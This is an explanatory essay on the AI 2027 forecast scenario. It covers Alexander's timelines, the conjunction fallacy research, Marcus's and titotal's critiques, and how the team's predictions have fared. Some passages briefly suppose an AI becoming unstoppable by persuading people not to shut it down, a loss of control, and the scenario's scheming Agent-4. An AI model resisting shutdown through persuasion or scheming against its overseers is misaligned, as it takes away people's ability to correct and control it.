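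His own view of outsiders has changed. In *My AI Opinions*, he says he once considered a pause unrealistic, but he now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before people lose the ability to stop AI. He "nervously but committedly" supports more activism for a pause.

### Persuasion beyond the human maximum

The team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion, and Alexander says they ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. He argues that if nature set a hard limit on running speed at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched together at that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt is far ahead of nearly everyone, which suggests that the record depends on how many people have tried. Charisma also has a few extreme outliers, such as Bill Clinton, so it would be a strange coincidence if the most charming person alive had reached the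 limit of what is possible.

This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the human record, but it gives little idea of how far above the record the ceiling is. Alexander notes that the speed of light is about ten million times Bolt's best. A cheetah, which like Bolt has to run on muscle and bone, is only two or three times faster than he is. Persuasion also depends on the listener. On a podcast about AI 2027, the forecaster Nate Silver said that good poker players can resist manipulation. His co-host Maria Konnikova, also a poker professional, replied that this is easier in a game where you know everyone is out to get you.

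In his takeaways, Alexander says the scenario would change little without superhuman persuasion. A year later he gave persuasion a bigger role. He now thinks an AI could most easily become unstoppable by talking people out of stopping it.

### What he believed a year later

*My AI Opinions* makes it possible to compare Alexander's own expectations with the story he helped to write. He starts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and estimates how long the later steps would take, assuming no pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war:

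| Step | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| From then until AI actually does half of them | under 3 years | under 10 years | no estimate |
| From then until AI clearly beats the top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| From then until AI could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

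Alexander expects AI to surpass the top geniuses before ordinary businesses have finished adopting the version that matched their employees. AI 2027 has the same order of events but a faster pace. In the future he considers most likely, AI reaches the first step in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. He puts the chance of doom at about 20%. He sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones and says he has not changed his mind since AI 2027, because his dates were already later than most of the team's.

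### New arguments or the telling?

Alexander said he had been thinking about these dangers for ten or fifteen years when he first read the scenario. He told Patel that a specific story "just made it so much more concrete", and gave the arms race with China as an example. He could suddenly see why people worried about an arms race, because it was obviously what would happen in that situation.

Alexander didn't mention any new evidence about China. In the scenario, one company was slightly ahead and its AI was about to speed up, so a danger he already knew about became the natural next event. Good prose can't explain this, because the scenario was still a spreadsheet at the time.

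Alexander also learned from the team's arguments. He said that talking to the team taught him a huge amount, and that when he asked whether they had considered some problem, Kokotajlo would nearly always say yes, there was a supplement on it. The software-only argument is one example, which a reader could accept or reject without having heard of OpenBrain.

Alexander never adopted the story's dates, which suggests that he didn't accept it uncritically. It seems to have shaped his sense of how the events fit together more than his sense of when they would happen. But neither of his lists includes the estimates he would have given before he opened the spreadsheet. A person can also doubt a story's dates and still find the rest of its plot more likely than he should.

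## Does a vivid story make its forecast seem more likely than it is?

A story becomes less likely with every event its author adds. This follows from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. A Chinese theft of Agent-2 followed by a superhuman coder can't be more likely than a superhuman coder. People often judge the detailed version more likely anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy, and they seem more prone to it when a scenario is well written.

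### What the experiments found

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said she had majored in philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects ranked eight statements about her by probability, and the great majority thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked "bank teller" as more likely.

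The detail about feminism fits Linda's character, and the causes that stories add have a similar effect. In another test, 58% of 115 students thought a man from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, errors fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks had made the pair feel likely. In AI 2027, nearly every event helps to cause the next one.

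Professionals make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so the detailed forecast seemed more than three times as likely.

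*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay from LessWrong, rejects the objection that the first group took the question to mean a suspension of relations without an invasion, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. A better objection is that the mention of Poland was useful information. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion could reasonably raise his estimate after being reminded of one. The two averages still can't both be right, but the first group may have made the mistake by overlooking a way for relations to break down.

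The same doubt applies to AI 2027. If Alexander was right that people needed to see the intermediate steps, a scenario could both make the forecast seem more likely and make readers' judgments more accurate.

Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) comes closer to testing imagination alone. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then judged the victory they had imagined to be more likely. The students already knew that either man could win, so imagining a victory gave them little new information. Later research found that repetition strengthens this kind of effect.

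The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts did worse than those committed to one big theory, because they could find something plausible in every story. Publishing rival scenarios is therefore not enough to fix the problem. Yitzi's slower timeline could make a delay seem more likely without making AI 2027 seem any less likely, unless readers also check that their probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

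None of these experiments used AI 2027, so they don't show how much it influenced its readers. They also show little about the effect of good prose. The Istanbul question mentioned the invasion of Poland in very plain language, and the estimates still went up. A badly written scenario would probably have some of the same effect. Alexander's rewriting could have strengthened that effect by getting more people to finish the scenario and picture its events.

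### How unlikely is the whole story?

Marcus brought up the Linda problem in his critique and then calculated a probability for AI 2027. He supposed that the scenario needs eight critical steps, gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent. Multiplying them gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He said he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

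The multiplication is correct, but the steps in AI 2027 are not independent. If an AI is excellent at writing code, an AI that is excellent at research becomes more likely. The right calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If the eight steps were so closely linked that they all happened or all failed together, each step's chance would still be 5%, but the chance of the whole story would also be 5%, more than a billion times Marcus's figure.

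The answer is just as sensitive to the 5%:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 20% | 3 in a million |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus mentions several of the steps he has in mind, such as making AI reliable and inventing neuralese, but never lists all eight, so it's hard to argue with him about any particular one. The 80% row is no better supported. The table does show that a person can consider every step likely and still expect the whole story to fail.

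Marcus also counts the story as failing if any step fails. This is right for the story as written, but a catastrophe could happen in many other ways. For example, OpenBrain could lose control of its AI without ever inventing neuralese. The probability of an AI takeover is the sum over all the routes to it, including those that nobody has written down. Marcus himself says that a late step would move the timeline back. That would delay the disaster without preventing it. Under the conjunction rule, the story can't be more likely than its outcome, but the rule puts no upper limit on the outcome's probability. Anyone who dismisses the outcome because the story is improbable therefore makes the reverse of the mistake people made about Linda.

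In a reply to Yitzi, Kokotajlo and colleagues used similar arithmetic to explain why AI 2027 has no stock market crash or war over Taiwan. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote or co-wrote the post containing the reply. Suppose a crash, a war and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in a story made of likely events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

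This is a good explanation of why the team's median was later than its mode, but it is also a good argument for the critics. An author who always writes down the most likely next event will produce a future with fewer interruptions than the real one will probably have, and that future is the only one the reader sees. The team's example also has Marcus's weakness, since a war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market. The more these shocks tend to come together, the lower the chance of at least one. If they always came together, that chance would be 30%.

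### The year in the title

The team did tell readers that 2027 was early. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, answered "Sort of no", and suggested treating AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw about an 80% chance that things would move more slowly. The difference between the mode and Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was in the first footnote on the scenario's website.

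But most people who hear of AI 2027 hear only its title. Kokotajlo said after publication that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between 2027 and 2028. He should have expected it, because a year in a title looks like a prediction to anyone who hasn't read the footnote. Alexander also hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". Carroll produced a similar effect by having students imagine an election result.

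In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He also said that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Several newspapers then reported that a leading expert had delayed his date for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers were comparing its old mode with new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

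The newspapers misunderstood the title, since the team had never been confident about 2027. But the team recruited a writer to help the public understand the project, so it can't blame the public entirely for the misunderstanding. "AI 2028" would have had the same problem. A subtitle giving the authors' median forecasts would have made the cover duller but reduced the confusion.

### Story, models and symmetric weapons

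In a long critique in mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal suggested that AI 2027 might have gone viral because it combined a compelling story with "seemingly-rigorous research". In titotal's view, the two made each other more convincing, because the story attracted readers and the graphs persuaded them to take it seriously.

The critique was about the timelines model. One version extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. The forecasters started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. They gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

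4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value, which is why Johnson's hypothetical sloth with an abacus did so well. A curve like this can be a fair approximation over a short period, but titotal argued that the team had given little reason to choose it over other curves that fit the same data.

A graph in the scenario also showed a curve that did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared versions of it online, and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model, and after checking it against model runs, he agreed that it wasn't representative. Technical readers could find this out by running the code, but to everyone else, a graph next to a story looks like the basis for it.

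Some evidence suggests that readers made this inference. One participant in the online discussion said that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the plot. The story also couldn't show some disagreements among the supplement's forecasters. FutureSearch (2025), for example, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters did. Habryka wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better off without supplements.

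Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, promised to fix several errors and unclear explanations, and paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their forecast was "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art". At first they said the critique wouldn't change their overall median much, then edited the reply to say it might. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Calling superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility is reasonable, and the model may well support it, but many readers had come away with a stronger claim.

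Another participant in the discussion objected to the storytelling itself, calling gripping stories a "symmetric weapon" that deserves suspicion by default. By that standard, the most entertaining parts of AI 2027 deserve the least trust. The term comes from Alexander's 2017 essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", where he argued that violence, rhetoric and narrative are symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. He considered logical debate asymmetric because it favors people who are right.

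As the objector understood him, Habryka saw storytelling as a valuable way to get people to engage with a subject. Habryka also said that before the publicity began, AI 2027 had gone through the most intense review of any big writing project he had seen, with long technical arguments. The objector accepted that the team had made many asymmetric choices, and wasn't accusing it of doing anything wrong. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), another reason for writing a story was that the team thought nobody had produced a good scenario that played events all the way through.

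Habryka's defense works better for the story than for the timelines model, which few of the reviewers had looked at. A plot also gives critics such as Wei Dai more to examine than a bare probability would. But a novelist could invent an equally exciting future that was wrong about everything, and a reader caught up in it wouldn't notice. AI 2027 is easier to prove wrong than a novel because it gives numbers for specific dates.

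### The record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on the things it could measure was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. The method compares how far a number moved with how far the scenario predicted it would. For example, AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

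The AI Futures Project averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75% in February. The project also judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but the authors were grading their own work, and some of the descriptions were already true at publication.

A single figure for pace makes sense only if the world is following the story's route at a different speed. The world departed from that route on one important point, the race between companies, which Harms had been right about. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, instead of the story's three to nine. Marcus was partly right to doubt that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. It helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the research.

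Over the same period, the two forecasters moved their own medians for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, the authors were most at risk of this bias, because they had spent more than a year rewriting the story. Yet both moved away from its dates while it was making them famous, so they were not so attached to the plot that they ignored evidence against it.

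AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding back toward the present, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The big change came on November 10, with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

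All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. That modal year had looked too early for most of 2025. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This is a success for the scenario, though less so for the team's models. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its newer model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. METR's estimate is also rough, since it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The most dramatic parts of AI 2027, such as Agent-4's scheming and the committee's vote, are still in the future, so no one can check them yet.

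To tell whether vividness misled readers, someone would need to know what they believed before and after reading the story and what the evidence justified at the time. Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't show that. If the intelligence explosion arrives in 2027, a reader who finished the story in April 2025 90% sure of it will have been right, but far more confident than any of the five people who wrote it. A reader who went from 1% to 10% may have been wise to change his mind even if it doesn't arrive.
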